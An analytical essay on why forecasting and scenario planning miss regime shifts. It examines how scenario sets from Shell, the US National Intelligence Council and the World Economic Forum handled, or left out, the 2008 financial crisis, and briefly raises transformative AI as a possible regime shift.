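# Why foresight misses regime shifts: the 2008 financial crisis and transformative AI

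## What is a regime shift, and what does foresight claim to do about one?

Foresight is organised work on possible futures, done to inform decisions now. Companies, governments and international bodies pay for it. It includes forecasts and scenario sets. A forecast states what will happen, usually with a date and a probability. A scenario set is two to four contrasting, plausible stories about the future, meant to be used together and not as predictions. Scenario planners have long argued that their stories prepare people for sudden change better than forecasts do. Yet the best-known scenario sets from the years before the 2008 financial crisis did not centre on a banking collapse. Forecasters and scenario writers now face a similar task with artificial intelligence, which some of them expect to change the world far more than the crisis did.

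### Regime shifts, bad years and fast trends

A regime shift is a lasting change in the rules that govern a system, so that patterns from its past no longer hold. For example, from 2011 the Swiss National Bank capped the value of the franc by buying foreign currency whenever the euro was about to fall below 1.20 francs. The exchange rate hardly moved from day to day under the cap. The bank removed the cap on 15 January 2015, and the franc rose 16% in a day.

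Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, applied banks' standard methods for estimating risk to 1,000 days of exchange-rate data and calculated the probability each gave to a jump as large as the Swiss franc's. For two methods the probability was too small to calculate. A third put such a jump at once in 2.1 million years, and only one, designed for extreme events, put it as high as once a century. After the jump, the same methods overestimated risk. Their estimates rose sharply because the data now included one enormous movement, even though that movement had removed its own cause by closing the gap between the capped price and the market price.

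The data held no sign of the break. People who looked beyond the data had reason to expect one, although nobody outside the bank could have known the date. Jordan (2015), the bank's chairman, described the cap as an "exceptional and temporary measure" in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, on the day he ended it. His deputy, Jean-Pierre Danthine, thought it had been "absolutely certain" that the cap would go (*SNB's Danthine*). Both men spoke after the event and had a decision to defend, but Danielsson, who had no such stake, also judged that the rising cost of the cap had made its end fairly likely.

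Economists have a compact way of writing this down. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, starts from a series *y* that follows the rule

*y*ₜ = *c*₁ + φ*y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where φ is the share of last period's value that carries over and ε is random noise that averages zero. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the series hovers around an average of *c*₁/(1 − φ). In a regime shift *c*₁ becomes *c*₂. Take φ = 0.5, *c*₁ = 3 and *c*₂ = 1: the average drops from 6 to 2. A forecaster who goes on using the old rule will then predict too high by 2 in a typical period, every period, however good the data. Such a jump in the average is a location shift, and it is a main cause of large forecast errors.

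A bad year, unlike a regime shift, is a temporary shock. In Hamilton's notation, it is one large negative ε. The series falls, some of the fall carries over into later periods, and then the series climbs back towards 6. The American recession of 2001 was roughly of this kind, since the wider economy dipped and recovered while the housing boom continued. A trend that runs faster than expected is also different from a regime shift, because nothing in the system has changed. The forecaster had the growth rate wrong from the start, and a better reading of the old data would have corrected it. In a regime shift, the old estimate was correct until the system changed. A single low reading fits both a bad year and a regime shift, and people may need several more readings before they can tell which they are in.

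Hamilton also gives each regime a probability of changing into another, which in principle would let a forecaster estimate the probability of a break. But he notes that the historical record usually contains few regime changes, so these probabilities are hard to estimate. His definition is broader than the one above because it includes regimes that reverse, such as ordinary recessions.

### The crisis of 2008

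US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. Lenders had given many mortgages to people with poor credit ("subprime" borrowers) and repackaged the loans as securities, which investors around the world bought, often with borrowed money. Prices then fell by over a fifth between early 2007 and mid-2011 on the index Weinberg uses, and by about 30% between mid-2006 and mid-2009 according to Rich's *The Great Recession*. Borrowers defaulted, the securities lost value, and nobody could be sure who held the losses. From August 2007 investors grew wary of commercial paper, the short-term debt that financed many of these holdings, and declined to renew it, which was in effect a bank run. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had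 to support the insurer AIG. A money market fund that held Lehman's paper could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors ran from similar funds. Credit became scarce, US output fell 4.3% from peak to trough, unemployment rose from under 5% to 10%, and much of the world went into recession.

The case for calling the 2008 crisis a regime shift is good, though it rests more on how the financial system worked than on how far output fell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, concluded that the events were "neither bumps in the road nor an accentuated dip" in the usual cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2007-2009 Recession* puts the drop in output much closer to other post-war recessions than to the Great Depression, when American output shrank by almost 27%. But financial markets, which had kept working through earlier recessions, stopped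 doing so. Some of the changes also lasted. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero by the end of 2008 and was still holding it there years later, and regulators rewrote the rules on how much capital banks must hold.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, distinguished the triggers of the crisis from the vulnerabilities of the financial system in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2012). Losses on subprime mortgages were a trigger. The vulnerabilities were the weaknesses in the system that let such losses do so much damage. It is much harder to foresee a trigger than to notice a vulnerability.

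Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies only the size of the change, so such AI could arrive as a steady trend that runs faster than most people expect, or as a regime shift, in which old relationships (between the number of workers and output, say) stop holding. A forecaster could prepare for the trend by getting its growth rate right, but that would not be enough to prepare for a regime shift.

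### Three tools and how they fail

Forecasts are most accurate when the future works like the past. In *Scenarios*, an article about his decade of planning at the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack (1985) argued that this makes them dangerous, because they are right often enough to win trust and then fail at the major turns, when a company most needs them. He cited five prominent American forecasters whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was for growth of 2.1% in 1982. The economy shrank by 1.8%. Forecasters can also miss an event because nobody thought to ask about it. Forecasting tournaments score people over many questions, and those with a record of unusual accuracy are called superforecasters. That record is good evidence of how well they forecast the kinds of events that come up often, but weaker evidence of how well they would forecast a break that happens once.

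A stress test estimates what a bank or an economy would lose in a given bad event. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5 to absorb losses. Its supervisors test a 10% fall in house prices, the analysts estimate a loss of 3, and the bank passes. That result doesn't show whether the bank would survive a 25% fall. It can mislead even if prices fall by 10%, because the bank's own lenders may panic and withdraw their money, forcing it to sell sound assets at a loss. A stress test can therefore fail because it tests the wrong event or because it misjudges how losses spread.

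Planners don't assign probabilities to the stories in a scenario set. Each story has to be plausible, meaning that its chain of causes makes sense. Planners sort the forces at work into uncertainties, which vary from story to story, and predetermined elements, which are trends they treat as certain in every story. Wack's example of a predetermined element was the flood that follows heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which is certain to reach the cities downstream within days. If planners wrongly treat a trend as certain, every story is wrong at once. All four of Shell's 1971 scenarios had the oil-producing governments raising their share of revenue at a renegotiation due in 1975, but the great price rise came in 1973. A set that contains the right story can also fail if its readers carry on as before.

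### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning grew out of military work. After the Second World War, planners for the US Air Force imagined how a surprise nuclear attack might unfold, and Herman Kahn, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, later took the technique to business through his Hudson Institute. A French school active in the same period was more interested in what ought to happen. Shell drew on both traditions. In 1965 it had introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history of the company's scenarios, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise that Kahn ran on the world in the year 2000.

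Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, crossed two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open up its oil market. This produced four scenarios, one for each combination. Planners now call this the scenario axes method, in which they cross on a grid the two driving forces they judge most important and most uncertain. Wack was disappointed with his scenarios, which offered managers only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The grid nevertheless became closely identified with Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, trace this to Peter Schwartz, a former head of the Shell team who promoted it at his consultancy.

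For the next round, Wack's team studied the oil producers one by one and found none that had both large reserves and a use for more money. Countries with oil to spare would soon be earning more than they could usefully spend, so they would gain by leaving oil in the ground. In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. Three included a supply disruption around 1975. The other three did not, and were mainly meant to show the managers how strange their own expectations were. One of these required huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. The managers were impressed, but Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios.

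In 1973 the team went further and treated the disruption as predetermined. It added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. In October Arab producers imposed an embargo, and within weeks crude oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11.

The reputation of scenario planning rests largely on this episode. In a history marking forty years of the practice, Shell credits the 1973 scenarios with billions of dollars in gains, and the magazine strategy+business says that scenarios also warned Shell's directors of the 1979 oil shock, the 1986 price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. But *Ghost in a Shell* describes the story as mythologised, and mentions a study at the rival company BP that also foresaw the producers restricting supply. Wilkinson and Kupers, former Shell insiders who admire the method,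 interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work and report "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated developments better than other companies.

### A fair test

Shell's *Global Scenarios 1998-2020* (1999) makes an ambitious promise on its opening page, that scenarios "help to prepare for discontinuities and sudden change". Scenario researchers call any break in a trend a discontinuity, whether or not it lasts. The same page describes scenarios as stories and "not forecasts". Speaking as head of the Shell team, Ged Davis said in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* (2002) that scenarios are not "projections, predictions or preferences" either. When colleagues congratulated the team on getting 1973 right, one member replied that they were not forecasters but "personal trainers".

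The defence that scenarios are not predictions has some force. A planner who offers three stories without probabilities is not refuted when events follow a fourth, and it would be unreasonable to fault a set of scenarios for missing a date. But the promise to prepare people for sudden change is a claim about results, and it can be false. If this defence excused every omission, no scenario set could ever fail, and there would be little reason to pay for one.

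A set of scenarios can be fairly judged by whether it contained the kind of break that came and whether it prepared its users. To meet the first test, a set published in 2005 needed a story in which banks failed and credit stopped, but it did not need to name Lehman or even subprime mortgages. The story also had to be one of the main ones, because after the event almost any passing remark about "financial instability" can look like foresight. Meeting the second test requires evidence that somebody decided differently because of the set, which is harder to find. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies in which foresight work improved their capacity to perceive and respond to change, but companies may not judge their own alertness reliably.

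Shell's 1972 scenarios pass the first test, although their timing was off by two years, and partly pass the second, since about a third of the company acted. Wilkinson and Kupers list the 2008 financial crisis among the events that did not fit the energy model behind Shell's 2007 scenarios. The team could still use that model to trace the effects of a deep recession, and within days of Lehman's collapse it had presented scenarios of recession and recovery to Shell's executive committee. These were probably useful to the committee, but they came after the break.

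## What did the scenario sets published before 2008 contain?

Shell, the US National Intelligence Council and the World Economic Forum all published scenarios of the world's future between 2004 and the start of 2008. Each covered the world economy over ten years or more, and none was written specifically for financial firms, unlike the scenarios Britain's financial regulator published in 2007. Before lenders pulled back in August 2007, none of the three organizations had made a banking collapse the subject of a main scenario. Debt, housing and financial crises appeared in their work, usually as a side effect of something else or as a problem for poorer countries.

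### Seven stories

Shell's planners built their Global Scenarios to 2025, published in 2005, around two shocks of 2001: the terrorist attacks of 11 September and the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts. In their view, people had lost confidence in their physical safety and in the honesty of markets, and they expected governments to restore both. The slide presentation *Shell Global Scenarios to 2025* (Snowdon, 2005) shows three competing goals as the corners of a triangle. Markets supply efficiency, the state supplies security through force and regulation, and communities supply social cohesion. Shell thought societies want all three but often have to sacrifice one, particularly after a shock.

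Each scenario lies along one side of the triangle, far from the opposite corner. Bentham (2006), the Shell vice-president in charge of the work, called these the "2 wins–1 loss" areas in *Responsiveness & Scenarios*, a talk at the Royal Society. In Low Trust Globalisation, markets stay open and the state polices them closely, so companies spend heavily on lawyers, accountants and proof of compliance, and social cohesion suffers. In Open Doors, people trust institutions and cooperate, and governments stay in the background. In Flags, nations and groups turn inward, distrust outsiders and restrict trade, which reduces efficiency.

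This rule made a banking collapse hard to fit into the scenarios. A collapse can reduce a country's output, employment and trust in institutions at the same time, and no side of the triangle describes a loss at every corner. Shell could still treat such an event as a push from one scenario towards another, much as it treated 9/11 and Enron. But the scenarios would then describe how societies settle down after the shock, and readers would have to imagine the shock itself.

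The National Intelligence Council's *Mapping the Global Future* (2004) contains four fictional scenarios that look ahead to 2020. Davos World is a letter from the head of the World Economic Forum to a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, about a boom led by China and India. In Pax Americana, the United States keeps its dominant position and shapes a new global order. In A New Caliphate, a movement driven by radical religious politics challenges Western norms. In Cycle of Fear, governments respond to the spread of weapons of mass destruction with security measures so intrusive that the world becomes Orwellian. Davos World mentions a possible economic meltdown, but tension over Taiwan would be the cause. Another set was made for the Council during 2008, as the crisis unfolded.

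Ged Davis, who had led the Shell team, was one of three futurists whom the Council invited to help launch its project, and the Council described its way of building scenarios as similar to Shell's. Agreement between the two sets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the Council and Shell had worked independently.

### Steady growth

In Shell's scenarios, the world economy grows by an average of 3.8% a year to 2025 in Open Doors, 3.1% in Low Trust Globalisation and 2.6% in Flags. The Council expected the world economy to be about 80% larger in 2020 than in 2000, or about 3% growth a year. In 2009 world output fell for the first time since the Second World War, by less than 1% when adjusted for price differences between countries and by about 2% at market exchange rates. On either measure, growth that year was more than 2.6 percentage points below the average in Shell's slowest-growth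 scenario.

That comparison is harsh, because Shell's figures are averages over two decades and 2009 was a single year. If the economy shrinks by 1% in one year and grows by 2.6% in each of the other nineteen, the average drops only to about 2.4%. A crash could therefore happen within any of the three scenarios without much changing its average growth rate, so nobody could have foreseen a crash from the averages. Managers who compared the scenarios could work out how slower growth would affect their plans, but not how a sudden stop would.

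Shell's slides also show the economy of 2025 as 40% larger in Open Doors than in Flags. At the stated growth rates, the gap after twenty years would be about 26%. That gap equals 44% of the economy of 2005, which may be what Shell's planners meant. Either figure is large for an oil company deciding how much to invest, so the range of growth rates did matter to the people who used it. However, the economy grew in every scenario.

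The Council expected "cyclical ups and downs and periodic financial or other crises", but thought the underlying growth had powerful momentum. In terms of Hamilton's equation, it expected some large negative shocks but no change in the average to which the series returns.

### Globalisation as a certainty

In both sets, globalisation was a trend unlikely to be reversed. Shell's *Signposts*, a supplement on the events of 2006 printed in February 2007, listed the predetermined elements common to all three scenarios: population growth, globalisation, and the United States and China as the leading powers. It called globalisation "virtually impossible to reverse". This fits poorly with Flags, in which countries curtail trade and people and money cross borders with difficulty. Shell's planners might have answered that Flags slows globalisation without undoing it, and they did read the protectionism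 of 2006 as resistance to a trend that would continue.

The Council opened its report with a table that set relative certainties beside key uncertainties. The first certainty is "Globalization largely irreversible". The second is a substantially larger world economy, and the uncertainties beside it include the gap between rich and poor, backsliding by fragile democracies and, last, "managing or containing financial crises". The Council did have the right topic, but listing growth as a relative certainty implies that the world economy would grow substantially whether or not governments contained their crises.

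The Council's analysts also asked what could derail globalisation. They thought it could be stopped only by a major war, which they considered improbable, or by a pandemic that killed millions in several large countries and halted travel and trade for a long period. They thought terrorist attacks, widespread cyber attacks or a popular backlash could slow it down. The pandemic warning proved sound in 2020. Their list includes war but not a failure of banks or credit, although the same report recalls that an earlier era of globalisation ended in "catastrophic war and global depression".

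Globalisation survived 2008 in the sense that world trade fell steeply in 2009 and recovered the next year. The certainty that globalisation would continue was therefore not plainly false, but it made a breakdown of world trade and finance look too unlikely to deserve its own scenario.

### Finance in the background

Finance plays a small part in each of Shell's scenarios. In Low Trust Globalisation, large companies borrow through bonds, private equity firms buy up smaller ones, and investors prefer short-term bets. In Flags, money moves across borders with difficulty. In Open Doors, financial markets have a bigger appetite for risk, so companies find capital more easily, while rating agencies question them constantly about their conduct. In all three, finance reacts to how much people trust each other and how strictly the state regulates, but it never starts the trouble. Open Doors has the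 biggest appetite for risk and the fastest growth, and Shell's summary of it includes no warning about where that appetite might lead.

In the supplement, Shell's planners were concerned about the cost of financial regulation. After the Enron scandal, Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies to have outside auditors check their internal controls. The planners judged that such rules had become a heavy burden on smaller firms and had driven share listings from New York to London. They did not discuss mortgage lending.

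The supplement does mention the American housing market. It reprints a newspaper report from September 2006 on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast, which expected the world economy to grow by 5% in both 2006 and 2007, completing the strongest four-year expansion since the early 1970s. The report lists among the IMF's main worries that the American housing market might cool faster than expected. On the next page, Shell's planners assess the IMF's work, but take from it only the contribution of developing countries to growth. A few pages later, they mention the "housing slump in the USA" as one of several setbacks that a "remarkably resilient" world economy had withstood, although most of the fall in American house prices was still to come.

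The planners came closest to anticipating the crisis in a sentence naming four kinds of event that could push the world decisively towards Flags: a natural disaster, a terrorist attack, economic volatility or a regional conflict. The designers repeated the sentence in large type beside the text but kept only the disaster and the terrorist attack, perhaps for lack of space. Even the full sentence does not explain how the volatility would arise. Its claim that an economic shock could make countries more nationalistic was sensible, and Shell could have built a scenario on it.

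The Council took financial crises more seriously, but expected them in other places. Its analysts described how Mexico in the mid-1990s and several Asian countries in the late 1990s suffered when foreign investors suddenly pulled their money out. They feared that China and India might be next, on an unprecedented scale, and doubted whether international institutions could prevent wider damage. They also reported RAND's estimates of how much each of eight setbacks, including a fragile financial system, would reduce China's yearly growth. The smallest estimate was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, for poverty, unemployment and social unrest, and the largest was 1.8 to 2.2 points, for an epidemic. RAND thought the setbacks would probably arrive in clusters, since financial distress would also worsen unemployment and corruption and drive away foreign investors. All eight together would cut growth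 by 7.4 to 10.7 points, enough to wipe it out.

That reasoning about clusters describes 2008 rather well, but the Council applied it to Beijing. Its executive summary describes the danger to the United States as coming from abroad, because deeper trade links would leave the American economy "more vulnerable to fluctuations in the fortunes of others", whereas in 2008 the damage spread from the United States to other countries.

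### The Forum's list of risks

The World Economic Forum combined scenarios with a list of risks rated by experts. Its 2006 report did not yet rank the risks. It had four main scenarios, which the World Bank's *Global risks in 2006* lists as an oil price shock, an influenza pandemic, terrorism and climate change. The Forum's *Global Risks 2007*, published in January 2007, rates the likelihood and cost of 23 risks over the next ten years. One of the five economic risks is a "blow up in asset prices/excessive indebtedness". The Forum's experts noted that house prices had doubled in real terms in most rich countries within a decade, that they had never been so high relative to incomes, and that many experts feared a major correction.

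According to TerraDaily, the World Economic Forum rated the likelihood of an asset-price collapse at the lower end of a 10–20% band, and its cost at more than a trillion dollars. Over ten years, that amounts to between 1% and 2% a year. The Forum's *How have global risks evolved* (2015) points out that this put the collapse among the top five risks of 2007 for both likelihood and impact, half a year before subprime mortgage defaults accelerated.

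The Forum deserves much of the credit it gives itself, because it named the right market in advance and attached numbers to the risk. But it mostly described a loss of wealth that leads people to spend less. Its note mentions effects on consumption, growth and the prices of other assets. The Society of Actuaries' *Glossary of Risks* (2011), an updated version of the Forum's list, defines the risk as a collapse in the value of houses and shares that fuels a recession. The worst damage in 2008 came from the run on short-term debt, and none of the 23 risks is a run on banks or a freeze in credit. In Bernanke's terms, the Forum had listed a trigger but left out the vulnerabilities, apart from the words "excessive indebtedness".

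The freeze does appear in the first of the same report's three scenarios. A new virus spreads from Asia in early 2008. In late February a large hedge fund fails because its assets have suddenly lost value, investors rush to follow one another, and liquidity dries up around the world. Central banks improvise, automated trading models fail to adjust, and the contagion continues. The scenario covers this in a few lines and then returns to the virus. By the summer of 2009, life is almost back to normal.

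In the other two scenarios, too, something outside finance causes the financial breakdown. One begins with floods, storms and a jump in global temperature. High oil prices drive investors out of American assets and burst the "housing bubble". As a result, people save more, which starts to correct long-standing imbalances in the world economy. The other begins when terrorists attack oil tankers in the Malacca Straits in 2008. Oil rises above $150 a barrel, central banks use up their ability to inject money, and a recession follows in 2009. It is worst in the United States, where falling asset prices cut spending. The date and place were right, and oil did reach about $147 in July 2008, but a manager who relied on this scenario would have prepared for trouble with oil.

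Citigroup, one of the Forum's partners in the report, supplied a bad case for financial markets in the oil scenario, in which shares fall by 15% over three months in the United States, Japan and the euro area. Between the start of September and late November 2008, American shares fell by about 40%, and that November the US government had to rescue Citigroup.

### What a list gives that a story does not

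A list covers more events than a scenario set and takes less work. The Forum's report included an asset-price collapse with only a name, a short note and a rating. A scenario set has room for very few stories, so including one event can mean leaving out another. The Council's team developed eight promising scenarios and published four.

Ratings are also easy to compare and revise. The Forum's experts thought that an oil price shock and a sharp slowdown in China were both likelier than an asset-price collapse, though each would cost less, between $250 billion and $1 trillion. Readers can check that ordering against later events. Oil prices spiked in 2008, and China did not have a hard landing in the following decade. A year after the first ratings, the experts had raised the likelihood of an asset-price collapse to above 20%, the highest band, according to *Global Risks 2008*, a blog post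 written as the crisis spread. Nobody can revise Shell's Flags scenario in this way, because Shell never stated how likely it was.

But a long list will almost always contain something that comes true. The Forum's experts judged that none of the 23 risks had improved since the previous year, and a reader who is told that nearly everything is becoming more dangerous learns little about where to look. The Forum's success was more than luck because it placed the risk that came true in its top five, but we cannot tell from one success whether its probabilities were sound.

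A list also leaves out the order of events. A treasurer whose company pays wages with one-month loans would learn from the Forum's rating that house and share prices might collapse, and perhaps sell some shares. A two-page story in which lenders stop renewing short-term loans would have prompted her to check when her own loans fell due. The Forum surveyed experts on which risks tend to go together and drew the links as a web, but conceded that correlations may not capture how one risk sets off another, and wrote its scenarios to fill that gap. In 2007 it therefore had a rating for a collapse in asset prices and a story that included a credit freeze, but the story was about a pandemic.

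The report also explains why connected systems fail. Each company on a shared network invests too little in reliability, because others bear part of the cost when it breaks down. The Forum's example was the European power grid, but the explanation also applies closely to banks that lend to one another.

By January 2008, financial risk had become a leading subject. PreventionWeb's summary of *Global risks 2008* mentions fears that the "liquidity crunch" would cause an American recession within twelve months, and a call for new thinking about risks to the whole financial system. Investors had begun to abandon commercial paper five months earlier, and the recession had started in December. The report could still have been useful, since Lehman's failure was eight months away, but it is much weaker evidence of foresight than the 2007 rating.

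### How Shell revised its scenarios

When Lehman failed, Shell's current public scenarios were its energy scenarios to 2050, published earlier in 2008. The crisis did not fit the model behind them. There are two scenarios in the set. In Scramble, governments rush to secure energy for themselves and put off hard choices until a crisis forces them to act. In Blueprints, coalitions of governments and companies act earlier, and a price on emissions gradually develops.

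*Signals & Signposts* (Shell, February 2011) describes the recession scenarios Shell had been using internally since September 2008. The two main scenarios were Severe-yet-Sharp and Deeper-and-Longer, and the planners added a third, Depression 2.0, which they thought unlikely. Shell reported that the two main scenarios had so far "bracketed actual developments". This is a modest success, because a range from a sharp recession to a long one rules out little.

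The planners also now expected slower growth than before the crisis and bigger swings, after some twenty years of unusual calm that economists call the Great Moderation. They gave three possible reasons for the slower growth: tighter financial regulation with less appetite for risk, a return to trade protection and competitive devaluation, and consumers who cared less for material goods. They accepted that financial innovation, which in theory helps people cope with shocks, had in practice let dangers build up across the system. In the Depression 2.0 scenario, all three causes of slower growth apply in full force, and a breakdown of free trade and capital flows could bring it about. Four years earlier, a Shell supplement had called globalisation virtually impossible to reverse. Shell now had a scenario for that reversal, though one with a low probability.

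Shell nevertheless kept Scramble and Blueprints. Its planners argued that the crisis would strengthen the trends in both scenarios without changing their direction, and that the likely delay to investment was more in line with Scramble. This is defensible for a company planning for 2050. Shell estimated that the crisis had set world energy demand back by two to three years, while on past patterns of development the underlying demand could triple between 2000 and 2050. But the price of oil fell by more than three quarters in the second half of 2008, and scenarios that are right about 2050 can still leave managers unprepared for such a fall.

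### The sets compared

| Set | Date | Scenarios | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, *Mapping the Global Future* | December 2004 | 4 | Mentioned, as an uncertainty and as a danger to emerging economies |
| Shell, Global Scenarios to 2025 and supplement | 2005 and February 2007 | 3 | Absent from the scenario summaries; the supplement mentions "economic volatility" |
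| World Economic Forum, Global Risks 2006 | 2006 | 4 main ones | Absent as a main scenario |
| World Economic Forum, *Global Risks 2007* | January 2007 | 3, and a list of 23 risks | Mentioned, as a rated asset-price collapse and as a side effect in the scenarios |
| World Economic Forum, Global Risks 2008 | January 2008 | A list of 26 risks | Central, five months after the credit squeeze began |
| Shell, energy scenarios to 2050 | 2008 | 2 | Absent from the model behind the scenarios |
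| Shell, recession scenarios | In use from September 2008, public in 2011 | 2, and 1 judged unlikely | Central, after the event |

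## How does scenario building filter out breaks?

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a survey of techniques, reports that the scenario axes method had become the default for consultants and their clients, and repeats another writer's description of it as the "gold standard of corporate scenario generation". Planners who use the method start with dozens of issues and reduce them to two, which become the axes of a grid. A banking collapse can drop out at any stage, even if nobody intends to exclude it. The scenarios that the US National Intelligence Council's planners built during 2008 are a good example, because both the finished text and slides from an early workshop survive.

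### A set built during the crisis

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Scenarios to 2025* contains three stories: Borrowed Time, Fragmented World and Constant Renewal. Mathew Burrows of the Council and Alexander Van de Putte of PFC Energy, a consultancy, directed the project, and Ann K. Holder wrote the scenarios. The project began in January 2008, drew on more than 200 people from about 40 countries, and held workshops and review meetings in Europe, Asia and North America. Inexperience can't explain the result, since the advisers included Peter Schwartz, the former head of Shell's team who had popularised the grid, and Cho Khong, who worked for Shell.

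The team finished the scenarios after Lehman's collapse, although it may have drafted parts of the stories before then. The web page for the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, the main report of the same project, lists the scenarios under February 2008, but that was the month of a workshop. Holder mentions Russia's August invasion of Georgia, and the team's conclusion recalls a time when Iceland, whose banks failed in October, was "still a solvent nation".

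### From sixty issues to two axes

The team gathered about 60 issues from desk research and interviews and sorted them into social, technological, economic, environmental and political issues. At this stage the banking crisis was on the list. One of the February slides for the National Intelligence Council's *Global Scenarios to 2025* (2008), by PFC Energy's analysts, is titled "decoupling or financial contagion?" The analysts thought that a mild American recession would barely affect the rest of the world, but saw a much higher risk of contagion through the financial sector. Investors had withdrawn from commercial paper, banks had taken hundreds of billions of dollars of troubled assets onto their own books, and lenders had lost trust in one another. "In effect, this has become a banking crisis," they wrote, in Europe as well as America. They doubted that sovereign wealth funds, which invest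 the savings of states such as Kuwait and Singapore, would put in enough money to make a difference. The slide dates from seven months before Lehman failed, and it describes the crisis better than anything in the scenario sets that Shell, the Council and the World Economic Forum had published up to 2007.

Participants in the workshops then judged each issue by its likely impact and its uncertainty. Planners call issues that score high on both "critical uncertainties". The finished set lists 32 of them in a table. Terrorism, water scarcity and Russia's economy are included, and fundamentalism appears twice, but no entry refers to banks, credit or debt. The nearest are "US economic fundamentals" and "Decoupling from US economy". The analysts' question is in the table, but without the half about financial contagion.

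The team did not explain the omission, but the ranking process suggests some reasons. Participants judged the issues against two questions they had identified with the team: how the world could achieve high and sustainable growth, and what the balance of power would look like in 2025. Next to these questions, a credit squeeze already under way could have looked like passing news. Participants also had little time, since the February agenda allowed one day to discuss the issues, rank them, agree on a grid and describe the stories.

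People also tend to rate issues one at a time, but some breaks come from several issues combined. The abstract of *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* uses the term "hidden discontinuity" for a development that arises from several trends, none of which need be spectacular. The 2008 crisis fits this description. Rising house prices, the repackaging of loans and heavy short-term borrowing might each have received a moderate score, but the damage came from all three together.

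The team chose two axes from the critical uncertainties, economic growth (from constrained to unconstrained) and multilateral solidarity (from "common cause" to "cross purposes"). After that, a banking collapse could hardly enter a scenario except as a cause of slow growth. Expensive oil, trade barriers or a Chinese slowdown would put the world at the same point on the axis, so the grid gave the planners no reason to choose one cause over another. But governments need to prepare differently for bank failures than for expensive oil.

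The team published stories for three of the grid's four corners. Borrowed Time combines growth with cross purposes, Fragmented World combines weak growth with cross purposes, and Constant Renewal combines growth with common cause. No story ends in the fourth corner, where growth is weak but countries work together. That corner resembles the winter of 2008 to 2009, when the governments of the G20, a group of large economies, coordinated their rescue measures while world output fell. Constant Renewal does pass through a slump before reaching growth, so the set partly covers this possibility.

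### What became of the crisis

Each story then has to fit its corner. In Borrowed Time the world economy must keep growing, so the financial crisis must be mild. Its effects "ultimately proved less damaging than originally feared", because Asian and Gulf sovereign wealth funds injected enough capital to restart growth. In February, PFC Energy's analysts had thought such a rescue unlikely. Holder's text also closely follows their remark that an American slowdown alone would have only a marginal effect elsewhere, but leaves out their next sentence, about the much higher risk of contagion. The project seems to have set aside its own analysis to make the story fit its corner.

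The planners can reasonably reply that a scenario set is supposed to contain contrasting outcomes, so a story in which the crisis fades does no harm if another shows it getting worse. The team also described Borrowed Time as "business as usual", a path it wanted readers to reject.

Fragmented World contains a global slump. Growth is low for years, inflation and unemployment are high, trade talks fail, and the recession deepens between 2022 and 2025. But no bank fails. The slump comes from protectionism, volatile fuel prices and governments too weak to cooperate. A central banker who prepared for this world would have worried about inflation, which fell after Lehman's collapse.

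Constant Renewal comes closer. It opens in mid-2009, as the crisis already under way spreads to emerging markets and sets off a more serious global recession. Later the dollar collapses and "the credit crisis deepens". Holder wrote nothing more about the deepening, and mentioned it in the same sentence as rising inequality and young people's online networks. Meanwhile, a hurricane closes the New York Stock Exchange for almost a month, Israel attempts a strike on Iran, and Pakistan falls apart. These shocks frighten governments into working together. An industry proposal for a group to monitor capital markets goes ahead, and the world moves towards steady growth.

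The axes method therefore allowed shocks, and the three stories are full of them. Some were well chosen, since a storm did flood the subways of lower Manhattan in 2012. But none of the stories is mainly about bank failures, although banks were failing as the team finished its work.

In the last step, the International Futures team at the University of Denver quantified the stories with its computer model of the world, and PFC Energy modelled energy demand. Modellers usually fit the equations in such models to past data, so the projected paths are smooth unless someone adds a shock by hand. The Council's planners did not describe how they treated the crisis in the model. In the Constant Renewal scenario, growth in developing regions stays above its 1995–2007 average even after the financial turbulence, while in Fragmented World growth in the large emerging economies falls sharply. In the winter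 of 2008 to 2009, the Council's web page for the main report still listed "unprecedented economic growth" among the forces that would strain the world's resources.

### Other scenario sets

One set of scenarios could be unrepresentative. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works evaluating scenarios that RAND researchers carried out for the European Environment Agency, cites a broader comparison. Van Notten and colleagues compared 22 scenario studies in 2005 and found discontinuities in 11. Ten of the 11 came from an intuitive process, in which people build the stories by discussion and judgement. None of the studies that relied on models included a discontinuity.

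Half is a respectable share, and it shows that scenario planners as a group do consider breaks. The result for models is harder to interpret. Perhaps models cannot easily produce a break, or people who want to think about breaks choose to write stories instead. Either way, a client who asked for numbers was likely to get a future without breaks. In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall*, van Notten (2005) concluded that scenario development is in theory a way to consider discontinuity, but that planners do not routinely use it that way.

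The RAND researchers also describe a review for the Hart-Rudman commission, which studied American national security at the end of the 1990s. The review covered 20 scenario studies, all of which tended to extrapolate the concerns of the day. The commission itself warned in 1999 of a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11, so it is possible to resist this tendency.

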